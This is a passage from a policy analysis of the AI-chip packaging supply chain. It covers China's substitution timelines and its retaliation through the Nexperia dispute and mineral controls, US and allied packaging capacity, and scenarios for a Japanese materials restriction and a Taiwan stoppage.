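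These calculations assume that Huawei bonds whole wafers together before cutting them, which can waste good dies by bonding them to bad ones. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones would avoid much of this waste, but the bonding machine would have to place each die separately with great precision.

Heat also limits stacking. A phone processor uses perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend chip uses hundreds, and stacking leaves less surface for heat to escape through. Two layers also wouldn't meet Huawei's 2031 target of 400 million transistors per square millimetre. Its phone chips had 155 million before stacking, so two full layers would reach about 310 million. Meeting the target would take a third layer, denser circuits or both. US controls already cover some of the tools for connecting more layers.

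The wafer bonders that Huawei needs to stack two layers of logic come mainly from Austria's EV Group, and no export control covers them. Nvidia also plans to stack logic, reportedly in 2028, using a much more advanced process. LogicFolding could therefore make Huawei's chips considerably better by the early 2030s and still leave them behind Nvidia's.

### How long each input would take

The ranges below are rough judgements. They count from December 2026 and assume that China needs enough of each input for about 1.5 million AI chips a year. Each range also assumes that Chinese companies can still buy the other inputs. If several governments cut off film, glass cloth and tools together, Chinese companies could work on all the replacements at once, but they would have to qualify the replacements in combination. That would take at least as long as replacing the slowest input alone, and probably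 longer.

| Input | Furthest stage with good evidence | Substitution time | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of about ten parts | Volume | 0–1 year | About 80% of packages work |
| Packaging of 15 or more parts | Plants under construction | 2–4 years | Success per part rises to about 99% |
| Large substrates | Production of smaller boards | 2–4 years | Film and glass cloth remain available |
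| Build-up film | Small sales, none known for AI chips | 3–6 years | Customers approve a Chinese film within two years |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Production with low yields | 3–5 years | Makers get new furnaces and raise yields at the same time |
| Hybrid bonders | Early validation | 3–5 years | Current machines pass validation by the end of 2027 |
| Testers for AI chips | Small share of the processor-tester market | 3–6 years | Chip designers agree to rewrite and recheck their test programs |

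## Anticipating retaliation

China does not need to replace a foreign input if it can make the supplier's government lift the control first. Before imposing a control, a government should therefore forecast how Beijing could retaliate. For each possible countermeasure, it should estimate what China can withhold, who would suffer, how soon, and how much the measure would harm China itself.

| What China can deny | Who would suffer | How soon | Cost to China |
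|---|---|---|---|
| Chips packaged at plants in China | Carmakers; AMD, which uses Tongfu's plant in Suzhou | Weeks | Idle plants, and customers who move their orders elsewhere |
| Minerals | Makers of magnets, cutting tools and chipmaking machines | Months, as stocks run down | Small lost sales now, more foreign competitors later |
| Access to its market | Exporters such as Nvidia and Japanese chemical companies | Days to months | Higher costs for Chinese buyers that have no local supplier |

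The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how China has used mineral controls, anti-dumping cases and antitrust reviews to retaliate against American chip controls. In September 2025, for instance, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust review. Those terms require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, which could help them stockpile before a control takes effect.

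### The Nexperia dispute

The clearest case of retaliation through the back end began in the Netherlands. Nexperia, a Nijmegen-based company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips, such as transistors and diodes, that carmakers use in large numbers. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law that no minister had used before. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), his order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business and staff for a year. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites "serious governance shortcomings" and says the aim was to keep Nexperia's products available in an emergency. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's shares under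 independent management.

China responded within days. On October 4, its commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese arm and its subcontractors from exporting finished chips. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from its packaging and test plant in Dongguan, according to the head of the Chinese arm, quoted in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). If plants outside China had made all the rest and had then raised their output by a fifth, total supply would have been only 36 percent of normal. Replacing all of Dongguan's output would have required them to more than triple their own.

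Carmakers felt the shortage in about four weeks. Honda halted a plant in Mexico in late October, and other companies warned that they might have to stop production. The chips are cheap, but carmakers could not finish cars without them. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* notes that the same thing happened during the pandemic, when one missing chip could hold up a whole assembly line.

The governments reached a partial settlement after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October. China began exempting chips for civilian use from its ban. On November 19, Karremans suspended his order after 50 days as a "show of goodwill", according to the Associated Press' *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands suspends Nexperia takeover order as China eases export curbs* reported that the suspension returned control to Wingtech,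 but the court's measures remained in force, and court-appointed officials still oversee the company.

The settlement also failed to restore wafer shipments between Nexperia's factories. The company's head office had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October, so the plant was allowed to export chips but had too few wafers to make them. The Chinese arm started looking for other wafers that quarter. It reached early production with Chinese manufacturers in July and August 2026, and it expects to source all wafers for its three main product lines within China by the end of the year. Nexperia is also adding capacity outside China, in Malaysia and the Philippines and with other manufacturers, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

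The fight over Nexperia's ownership continues. On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court confirmed that its officials could look for new investors and ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them or face fines totaling up to €300 million. Wingtech says the officials want to leave it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny that they are trying to divide Nexperia or preparing to sell a majority stake. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Nexperia is also suing Wingtech and others for damages it puts at $2 billion, Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reported.

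Retaliation also hurt the Chinese side. Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70 percent in 2026 by mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Industry insiders told Yicai that rival chipmakers had probably taken some of the Chinese arm's customers.

### Why chips made in Europe were exposed

Nexperia makes its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but carmakers can't use the chips on them until they have been cut out, packaged and tested. Most of the chips went to Dongguan for this work and then left China as Chinese exports, so Beijing could block them even though their circuits were made in European factories.

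Even a widely available service can give a government leverage for as long as it takes customers to move their orders. Nexperia's customers should have been able to find alternatives, because ordinary assembly is spread across many countries. Rhodium Group similarly says that simple chips are in theory much easier to replace than chips that run a manufacturer's own software. But carmakers had only weeks of stock, and a year later Nexperia was still adding capacity.

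An analyst can find similar risks by recording where each chip goes through final packaging and testing. China couldn't retaliate in this way against most of Nvidia's AI processors, because TSMC packages them in Taiwan. AMD is more exposed because it relies on Tongfu's plant in Suzhou.

### Minerals and the Affiliates Rule

China's mineral controls have followed American chip controls closely. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as industrial diamond. It also banned exports of any dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths to all countries.

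The next round began with the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, the date of the Dutch order. The rule extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. For example, it would stop a listed company from buying packaging tools through an unlisted subsidiary. It would also cover Nexperia, because BIS had listed its owner, Wingtech, in December 2024. In October, China added five rare earths to its export controls and extended the controls to some foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. This extension was similar to the American foreign direct product rule.

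In November 2025, the two governments suspended these measures for a year. They did not reach a permanent agreement in that time, so they extended the suspensions by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold until January 10, 2027. China's October 2025 controls are on hold until the same day, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The ban on gallium and the other materials is on hold until January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

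The pause never covered two Chinese measures. The ban on dual-use exports to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), and so do the April 2025 licence requirements, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

The matching dates make the Affiliates Rule part of a bargain over minerals. If the rule returned, China would have a reason to bring back its October controls, and Nexperia would face American restrictions as long as Wingtech owned it. The court-appointed officials cite export controls in several countries as a reason not to return control to Wingtech. Reducing Wingtech to a minority owner would take the rest of the group below the rule's 50 percent threshold.

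An earlier exchange shows that mineral controls can win concessions on chip technology. In July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS dropped licence requirements for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies.

### Which minerals packaging needs

Few of these materials go into an AI chip's package, but some are important to the machines that make it. The uses in the table are general industry knowledge.

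| Material | Chinese restriction in December 2026 | Use in the back end | Where else a cut would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial diamond | Some US and worldwide controls on hold | Blades and wheels that cut and thin wafers | Machine tools |
| Yttrium | Licence needed; little reaches Japan | Coatings that protect etching machines | Jet engines and wafer factories |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Licence needed; none reached Japan in early 2026 | Magnets in some machines' motors | Electric cars and missiles |
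| Gallium and germanium | Ban on sales to the US on hold | Little in packaging itself | Radar, power chips and optical links |
| Antimony | Ban on sales to the US on hold | Flame retardants in some plastics | Batteries and ammunition |
| Tungsten | Some forms no longer reach Japan | Little in packaging itself | Cutting tools for car plants |

Industrial diamond is the material most directly connected to packaging, because every packager cuts wafers with diamond blades that wear out. But China's controls cover only certain diamond products, so an analyst would need to ask blade makers which grades they buy and from whom. A yttrium shortage would take effect more slowly, as the protected parts in machines wore out. Restricting gallium, germanium, antimony and tungsten would mainly create general pressure, because losing them would hurt industries with more political influence than packaging.

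Pao (2026) reports in *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* that chipmakers in the United States and Britain can still get enough material, though with more paperwork and at higher prices. The US Defense Department is also investing $174 million in a gallium plant in Australia that should produce 100 tonnes a year, so China's threats are helping to create new competitors for its own mineral producers.

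### Who pays when an ally controls the input

The government that can restrict an input is often not the one that gains most from doing so. Slowing China's AI development is mainly an American aim, but Japan controls the build-up film, South Korea most of the HBM, Taiwan most of the advanced packaging and the Netherlands some of the bonding machines. China can retaliate against the ally that imposes a restriction without retaliating against the United States.

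China's treatment of Japan in 2026 shows how retaliation could work. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan might intervene if China used force against Taiwan. On January 6, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and to anyone whose use of them would add to Japan's military capabilities. GvW's *China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to Japanese Military* (2026) explains that the ban also applies to foreign companies that pass on Chinese goods. In February, China barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 others on a watch list. The watch list includes Subaru and the electronics maker TDK, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control concern list including 20 Japanese entities* (2026). In June, China added 20 more organisations to each list, according to China Daily's *China tightens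 dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).

The trade figures show that civilian industry suffered too. China's exports to Japan of dysprosium, terbium and some forms of tungsten were zero in the first months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). In October, Japan had only a few months' supply of yttrium, according to *FT* (Naumova, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Yttrium sold for $9 a kilogram in China and $1,150 to $1,175 elsewhere. Japanese officials asked the US government and large American companies to persuade Beijing to ease the controls, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026).

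China has also restricted a Japanese export that it thinks it can do without. On January 7, it opened an anti-dumping case on dichlorosilane, a chemical that chipmakers use to deposit thin films on wafers. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) says the price of Japanese imports fell 31 percent between 2022 and 2024, harming Chinese producers. The case led to the steep import deposits that China imposed in September. Li (2026), in *China's DCS probe against Japan shows where substitution is viable*, interprets the case as a sign of where Chinese suppliers can take over. If so, Japanese makers of back-end materials that China can't yet replace have less to fear from import restrictions, but Japanese companies that need Chinese minerals are still exposed.

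This dispute shows that China can hurt Japan for a year while keeping its truce with the United States. But it was about Taiwan, so it doesn't prove that China would respond the same way to a control on film.

The other allies have different weak points. Samsung and SK hynix own large memory factories in China that depend on both Chinese officials and American licences. In 2017, after South Korea accepted an American missile defence system, China restricted tourism to South Korea and closed many stores owned by the South Korean retailer Lotte. Taiwanese companies have plants on the mainland, but Taiwan's greatest risk is military, including a blockade. In the Nexperia case, the Netherlands made the decision and carmakers in other countries lost chip supplies. An American official who asks an ally to impose a control should therefore expect the ally to want something in return, such as emergency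 supplies or a promise to be included in any truce with Beijing.

### A hypothetical restriction on film and glass cloth

Suppose that in 2027 Japan stops licensing build-up film (ABF) and low-expansion glass cloth (T-glass) for Chinese AI chipmakers. This scenario is hypothetical, and all its figures are assumptions. China needs enough of both for 1.5 million AI chips a year, or 125,000 a month. Its companies have six months' stock, partly in finished substrates because film may expire. They can still get 30 percent of what they need, and a full replacement takes four years, which is within the range of earlier estimates for both materials. The production that China loses, in months, is

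L = (1 − r) × M − S

Here r is the share of supply that continues, M is the number of months until a replacement or a settlement, and S is the stock in months of normal use. With these figures, L is 0.7 × 48 − 6 = 27.6 months of normal use, or about 3.5 million chips. The shortage would begin after 6 / 0.7 = 8.6 months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Supply that continues | Months until replacement or settlement | Stock in months | AI chips lost |
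|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 30% | 48 | 6 | 3.5 million |
| Larger stock | 30% | 48 | 18 | 2.0 million |
| Faster replacement | 30% | 24 | 6 | 1.4 million |
| Substrates keep arriving | 90% | 48 | 6 | None |
| Japan settles early | 30% | 9 | 6 | About 40,000 |

A bigger stockpile or a faster replacement would reduce the loss, but continued supply or an early settlement would almost eliminate it.

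Supply could easily continue, because Chinese factories use the same materials for other products. If AI chips accounted for a tenth of the film that China buys, diverting about 8 percent of the rest would replace everything the AI chipmakers had lost. Diverted film might need new tests, but probably fewer than film from a new supplier. AI chipmakers could also buy finished substrates from Taiwan or South Korea. To close these gaps, Japan would have to restrict film for every substrate maker in China, including foreign-owned ones, and persuade Taiwan and South Korea to restrict substrates. A control that broad would give China far more reason to retaliate.

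China would probably start with measures it has used before, such as putting more Japanese companies on its lists and opening more anti-dumping cases. It could then cut off the rare earths and refined tungsten that still reach Japan. The forecast should count only the harm these steps would add, since the 2026 curbs are already affecting Japan. Light rare earths deserve particular attention because, according to The Straits Times, they are not under Chinese export controls and shipments to Japan have continued without major disruption.

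Most of the cost would fall on companies other than Ajinomoto. If China accounted for a fifth of Ajinomoto's electronic materials sales, a complete ban would cost the company about $130 million a year. The car industry produces about a tenth of Japan's economic output, or roughly $400 billion a year. A mineral shortage that cut the industry's output by 1 percent would cost $4 billion, about 30 times Ajinomoto's loss. Recycling would help with tungsten, since Mitsubishi Materials already gets about 70 percent of its raw material from scrap.

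Japan would also run short before China. Its stocks of yttrium would last a few months, while China's chipmakers would have more than eight months before they had to cut production. Japan would therefore come under pressure to settle before the control had reduced China's output.

The two sides would most likely settle by suspending their restrictions, as in the disputes of November 2025. Japan might resume licences for customers it considered civilian, in return for yttrium and magnets. If it did so after nine months, China would have lost about 40,000 chips, roughly ten days' production, and its companies could use the pause to build up their stocks. Japan could hold out longer if it stockpiled minerals before announcing the control or if the United States shared its own supplies. Without either, the control would probably fail even if no film leaked.

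### Whether obscure inputs provoke less retaliation

Restricting build-up film might be safer than restricting Nvidia's chips, because few people have heard of it and a control that attracts little publicity puts less pressure on Beijing to respond in public. China's curbs on Japan give this idea some support. The Straits Times reports that they appear designed to cause pain without provoking the United States, and they fall mainly on little-known materials such as intermediate forms of tungsten. By June, Tokyo's public response had been to join a G7 pledge to rely on no single country for more than 60 percent of its rare earths by 2030. But Japan may have held back because it depends on China, not because the materials are obscure.

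Other cases point the opposite way. China banned gallium and germanium exports a day after the United States restricted HBM and packaging machines, neither of them widely known. BIS also expanded the Entity List that day, so it is impossible to say which measure provoked the response. China's broadest rare-earth controls came within two weeks of the Affiliates Rule, a technical change to an ownership test. Japan's 2019 controls on three little-known chemicals led South Korean consumers to boycott Japanese beer and cars.

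Leaving a control unannounced probably protects against retaliation more than choosing a little-known input does. If Japan delayed individual licences without announcing a policy, China would find it harder to prove that a restriction existed, and both governments could settle without a public defeat. The affected companies would still notice within weeks and could complain to Beijing. A forecast of retaliation should therefore give more weight to how much the target would lose, and to whether the control was publicly announced, than to how well known the input is.

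## Reducing the exposure of the United States and its allies

TSMC has made chips in volume in Phoenix, Arizona, since late 2024, but it doesn't package them there. In July 2026 the plant produced some of the first American-made GB300s, an upgraded version of Nvidia's Blackwell, and TSMC flew them to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*).

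All of TSMC's American-made chips made this trip of about 7,000 miles in July, according to James's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (2026). Benzinga's *AI's Hidden Choke Point* (2026), citing CNBC, reported the same in April. The share has probably changed little since then, because neither TSMC nor Amkor has opened a plant in Arizona that could take over the work. TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026) says only that "many" of the chips return to Asia, so a few may go elsewhere.

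A stoppage in Taiwan would strand the dies sent there from Arizona for packaging, much as China's export ban stranded Nexperia's European-made chips. This is a bigger problem than the flight itself, which is minor. More wafer plants in Arizona won't fix it and could increase the number of dies sent to Taiwan. According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, the state is expected to have about 30 percent of TSMC's 2-nanometre and more advanced capacity once the company finishes all the plants it has announced.

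### Packaging plants in Arizona

TSMC broke ground on its own packaging plant in Phoenix in early 2026. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, said the company aims to offer CoWoS and chip stacking there "before 2029", according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). TSMC lists two packaging plants in its current Arizona plans and intends to build more, but it has not published their capacity.

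TSMC's first US packaging plant may do only part of the packaging. DQIndia's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production* relays a Taiwanese report that the first plant will stack dies and attach them to interposers, and that the second will package on panels. If so, another company would have to mount the first plant's assemblies on substrates and test them.

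The size of TSMC's U.S. investment also doesn't show how much packaging the company will build. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives a total of $265 billion for 12 facilities, with no separate figure for packaging. Faisal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (2026) reports that President Trump gave a total of $365 billion at a ceremony on December 4, but that TSMC told Reuters the extra $100 billion was the sum it had already announced in July. In its announcement that day, TSMC also did not specify which packaging lines would handle which chips, or when, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

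Amkor's first building in Peoria, near Phoenix, should be finished around mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. Once fully equipped, it could process about 25,000 wafers a month, according to MarketBeat's *Amkor Technology Details $7B Arizona Expansion, Advanced Packaging Push Under New CEO*. In June 2026, TSMC agreed to buy packaging and testing services from Amkor in Arizona for ten years.

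Amkor announced in September that customers had committed to more than the first building could handle. It raised its planned investment from $7 billion to $12 billion and will add 60,000 square metres of cleanroom to the original 33,000. Construction of this second phase should begin in late 2027 and end by late 2029. If capacity grows in proportion to floor space, the second phase would add about 45,000 wafers a month, for a total of around 70,000, but probably not before 2030.

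Amkor's schedule for the first phase leaves less than a year between finishing the building and starting production. TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona wafer plant in 2025 and does not expect volume production until the second half of 2027. Packaging lines are simpler than wafer plants, so Amkor may well be faster, but it still has to install equipment, raise yields and get each customer's approval. Domino Theory's *Advanced Packaging Is the Latest AI Bottleneck* attributes the difficulty of copying Taiwan's tightly integrated packaging industry abroad to technical complexity and cultural differences.

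Both companies will depend on imported parts. As of July, no American plant made or packaged HBM, and James notes that substrate production is concentrated in Japan and Taiwan. Amkor's customers usually supply the memory, and Amkor can't build the package without it. In April 2026 Amkor warned investors of delays in substrates, memory and advanced logic dies, according to MarketBeat's *Amkor Technology Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

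### Intel's EMIB

Intel can offer an alternative sooner. A new version of its EMIB method, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the silicon bridges so that they can also carry power. Kwon (2026), in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*, reported from a December 4 briefing that Intel has made the first batches for a customer and plans to increase production in 2027. Intel has also validated HBM from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for these packages.

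Customers are starting to commit to Intel's packaging. Microsoft agreed in November to use EMIB for its own AI chips. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) describes Microsoft as the first company to do so publicly. Intel also counts Amazon and Cisco as packaging customers. An analyst quoted by Benzinga thinks some companies want to show the US government that they do business with Intel, and that packaging is the least risky way to do it. Some orders may therefore be small.

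Intel's lower packaging yield is a concern. Its EMIB-T yield had reached 90 percent by August, according to *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, 2026), while TSMC reports more than 98 percent for its large packages. At those rates, Intel would lose about five times as many packages as TSMC, along with the scarce memory inside them. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) notes that Intel still has to show that it can assemble its new package in large enough numbers.

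EMIB also increases dependence on substrates. Intel's new package measures 120 by 120 millimetres, compared with about 80 by 80 for existing large packages, so its substrate has about 2.25 times the area and has to hold 20 bridges instead of 12. A chip designer that moves from CoWoS to EMIB depends less on Taiwan for packaging but needs more of the film and glass cloth that come mainly from two Japanese companies.

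Intel will do some of its packaging in Malaysia instead of the United States. It reopened a plant in New Mexico for packaging in January 2024, with $500 million from the US government, according to Ars Technica's *Intel is going all-in on advanced chip packaging* (2026). It now plans to spend about $2.7 billion over two years on equipment for its packaging site in Penang, where construction is 99 percent complete. A Malaysian plant could keep operating through a blockade of Taiwan, though it would still need dies, memory and substrates from elsewhere.

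### Memory, panels and other Asian sites

SK hynix plans to package HBM in West Lafayette, Indiana. When it announced the $3.87 billion plant in April 2024, it expected mass production to begin in the second half of 2028. The plant would give American packagers a nearby source of finished stacks, but the memory dies inside them would still come from South Korea. It would therefore reduce exposure to a halt in Korean packaging much more than to a halt in Korean memory production.

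Packaging on panels (TSMC calls its version CoPoS) could raise output with fewer new plants. A square panel 310 millimetres wide would hold 16 packages of 5.5 reticles each in a straight grid, compared with nine on a round wafer. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC is speeding up the technology to ease cost and capacity limits. According to TrendForce, large-scale production is due to start around the end of 2028 in Chiayi, Taiwan. CoPoS will therefore ease the shortage but will not reduce the exposure to Taiwan until TSMC opens a panel line abroad.

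South Korea offers the quickest way to reduce exposure because Amkor already does advanced packaging there. Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, called the Korean site a "short midterm bridge to the U.S.", and most of the company's increase in equipment spending in 2026 is going there. South Korea also makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and some large substrates. Revenue at Amkor's Vietnamese plant is expected to double in 2026, but a plant that assembles simpler chips would need new equipment before it could package AI processors.

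| Remedy | Volume production | Capacity | Status in December 2026 | Cost | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | By 2029 | Unpublished | Early construction | Part of $265 billion | Imported HBM and substrates |
| Amkor, Arizona, phase 1 | From early 2028 | 25,000 wafers a month | Under construction | $12 billion for both phases | Imported HBM and substrates |
| Amkor, Arizona, phase 2 | Probably 2030 | Perhaps 45,000 wafers a month | Construction due in late 2027 | Included above | Imported HBM and substrates |
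| Intel's EMIB-T | 2027 | Unpublished | First batches made | $2.7 billion for Penang | HBM and very large substrates |
| SK hynix, Indiana | Second half of 2028, under the 2024 plan | Unpublished | Not yet producing | $3.87 billion | Memory dies from South Korea |
| CoPoS | Around the end of 2028 | Unpublished | In development | Unpublished | First lines in Taiwan |
| Amkor, South Korea | Already producing | Site total unpublished | Expanding | Unpublished | Substrate materials from Japan |

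### What governments have paid for

The US government began to treat packaging as a weakness after a supply-chain review in 2021. Only 46 of the 373 plants owned by packaging companies that year were in the United States, according to CSIS's *CHIPS+ and Semiconductor Packaging*. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing, including packaging, and a separate $11 billion for research. The research money included an initial $2.5 billion for a National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program.

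The factory subsidies have survived better than the research programme. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back up to $7.4 billion that the Biden administration had set aside for Natcast, the non-profit that was supposed to run the national chip research centre and a pilot line for packaging in Arizona. That month the government also turned Intel's remaining grants into a stake of about 10 percent in the company.

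Amkor told investors in March 2026 that its original $7 billion plan could bring up to $2.8 billion in government support. Most of that would probably come from a tax credit, which Congress raised from 25 to 35 percent in 2025. On $7 billion, the credit would be worth up to $2.45 billion. Amkor also has a CHIPS Act grant of up to $407 million.

Amkor's second phase may get less from the tax credit, which covers only projects whose construction begins by the end of 2026. Amkor doesn't plan to start that phase until late 2027. Congress set the deadline in the CHIPS Act and left it unchanged when it raised the credit's rate. Unless Congress extends the deadline or the tax authorities treat both phases as one project, Amkor could lose a credit worth well over $1 billion. Extending the deadline for packaging plants would be a simple way to protect capacity that customers already want.

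Tariffs have put less direct pressure on packaging. In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips but exempted those for American data centres. Most AI processors go to data centres, so the exemption removed much of the incentive to package them in the United States. World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* says American-made chips cost over 25 percent more than Taiwanese ones, so a 25 percent tariff might not close the gap even without exemptions.

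The tariff threat helped produce a trade agreement with Taiwan in January. The Commerce Department says the agreement provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring other parts of the supply chain to the United States. Under the terms announced then, Taiwanese chipmakers that build American plants can import a quota of chips free of the tariffs. The agreement encourages construction in general, so whether it reduces exposure depends on how much of the money goes to packaging, memory and substrates. Washington has changed its tariffs often, so these terms may have changed since.

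### Stocks and purchase agreements

A stock of finished chips is the only remedy that works on the first day of a disruption, but it is expensive. DIGITIMES forecasts 26 million high-end AI chips for 2027, or about 2.2 million a month. At $30,000 each, a month's stock would cost $65 billion, though the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves cost them much less. The stock would also lose value whenever a better chip came out, and data-centre owners would rather use scarce chips than store them.

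Stockpiling the parts that new packaging plants import would be cheaper. Palliser's figures imply a price of under $400 per substrate, so enough substrates for a month's chips would cost less than $900 million. The buyer would have to replace them with each chip generation, and could use them only if a packager outside Taiwan had already qualified the chip.

Purchase agreements can help get packaging plants built. Some of Amkor's customers have take-or-pay contracts, which oblige them to pay for capacity whether or not they use it, and others pay in advance or contribute to the investment. These commitments reduce the risk that Amkor builds a plant and then loses its customers to cheaper plants in Asia.

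A long-term packaging contract with TSMC does little for resilience if the work takes place in Taiwan. Nvidia has reserved most of TSMC's most advanced packaging capacity, which protects its supply from rival buyers but not from a blockade. To protect against a blockade, a contract would have to name a plant outside Taiwan and require the packager to qualify the customer's chips there in advance.

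### If Taiwan's packaging stopped for six months

Suppose an earthquake or a blockade stops all advanced packaging in Taiwan for six months. Other sites can cover 15 percent of normal need, and customers have finished chips worth one month's need. The unmet share is

U = 1 − c − I / M

Here c is the share of need that other sites cover, I is the inventory in months of need, and M is the length of the stoppage in months. In a six-month stoppage, other sites supply 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 months of need and the inventory supplies 1 month, or 1.9 months in total. About 68 percent of need goes unmet. At the 2027 rate of 26 million chips a year, that is almost 9 million chips.

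The 15 percent figure is probably too high for today. TSMC packages about 86 percent of high-end AI chips, and part of the rest comes from ASE and SPIL, which also do much of their work in Taiwan.

The table shows how much of the total need new capacity would cover. It assumes a need of 250,000 wafers a month, roughly the capacity UBS expects the industry to have at the end of 2027. Amkor's first phase would cover 10 percent of that need, and both phases together would cover 28 percent.

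| Case | Cover from other sites | Inventory | Unmet over 6 months | Unmet over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 15% | 1 month | 68% | 77% |
| Amkor's first phase | 25% | 1 month | 58% | 67% |
| Both phases | 43% | 1 month | 40% | 49% |
| First phase, with substrates for only half its output | 20% | 1 month | 63% | 72% |
| Two more months of inventory, no new plant | 15% | 3 months | 35% | 60% |

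Extra inventory is more useful in short disruptions and new plants in long ones, because a plant that covers 10 percent of need takes ten months to supply as much as one month's inventory. Two extra months of inventory would supply more than both phases of Amkor's campus over six months, but less over a year. The figures for both phases are also optimistic, because need will probably have grown by 2030. If it doubled to 500,000 wafers a month, the two phases would cover only 14 percent.

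The cause of the stoppage matters even more. An earthquake might damage the packaging plants in Chiayi and leave most of TSMC's wafer plants working. Packagers abroad could then use dies from Taiwan. A blockade would cut off those dies as well, so packagers abroad could use only dies made elsewhere or already in stock. The real value of c would be

c = min(d, p, h, s)

where d, p, h and s are the shares of need that logic dies, packaging, HBM and substrates from outside Taiwan could cover. Suppose packaging abroad could cover 25 percent but logic dies only 10 percent. Then c is 10 percent, and 73 percent of need goes unmet over six months. Amkor's plant would sit partly idle, and a second plant would add nothing.

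In a blockade of Taiwan, Arizona's wafer plants and packaging plants are useful only together. Substrates could be the next limit, since Taiwanese companies make many of them and supply some of the yarn for T-glass. A government that subsidises packaging should therefore compare the shares of wafers, packaging, substrates and T-glass that would still be available, and spend first on the smallest.

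### Whether this weakens Taiwan or joint control

Some people worry that moving chip work out of Taiwan will make the island less safe. According to the "silicon shield" argument, the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips makes China more hesitant to attack Taiwan and gives the United States more reason to defend it. If American companies could package their AI chips at home, both effects might weaken.

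The plans are too small for that to happen soon. TSMC is also adding three packaging plants in Chiayi, Taiwan, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. If TSMC reaches the reported 260,000 wafers a month by 2028, Amkor's first phase would have less than a tenth of TSMC's capacity. Even after TSMC finishes all its announced Arizona plants, about 70 percent of its most advanced wafer capacity will be outside the state, nearly all of it in Taiwan.

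Dependence on Taiwan can also work against it. A country that would lose two-thirds of its AI chips in a blockade has strong reasons both to help Taiwan and to press it to settle quickly with Beijing. Allies with other sources could hold out longer. Fortune reported in March 2025 that Taiwan's president had called TSMC's Arizona investment the "best model" for a supply chain that excludes China. He was under American pressure, so his praise is only weak evidence that he thought the investment would make Taiwan safer.

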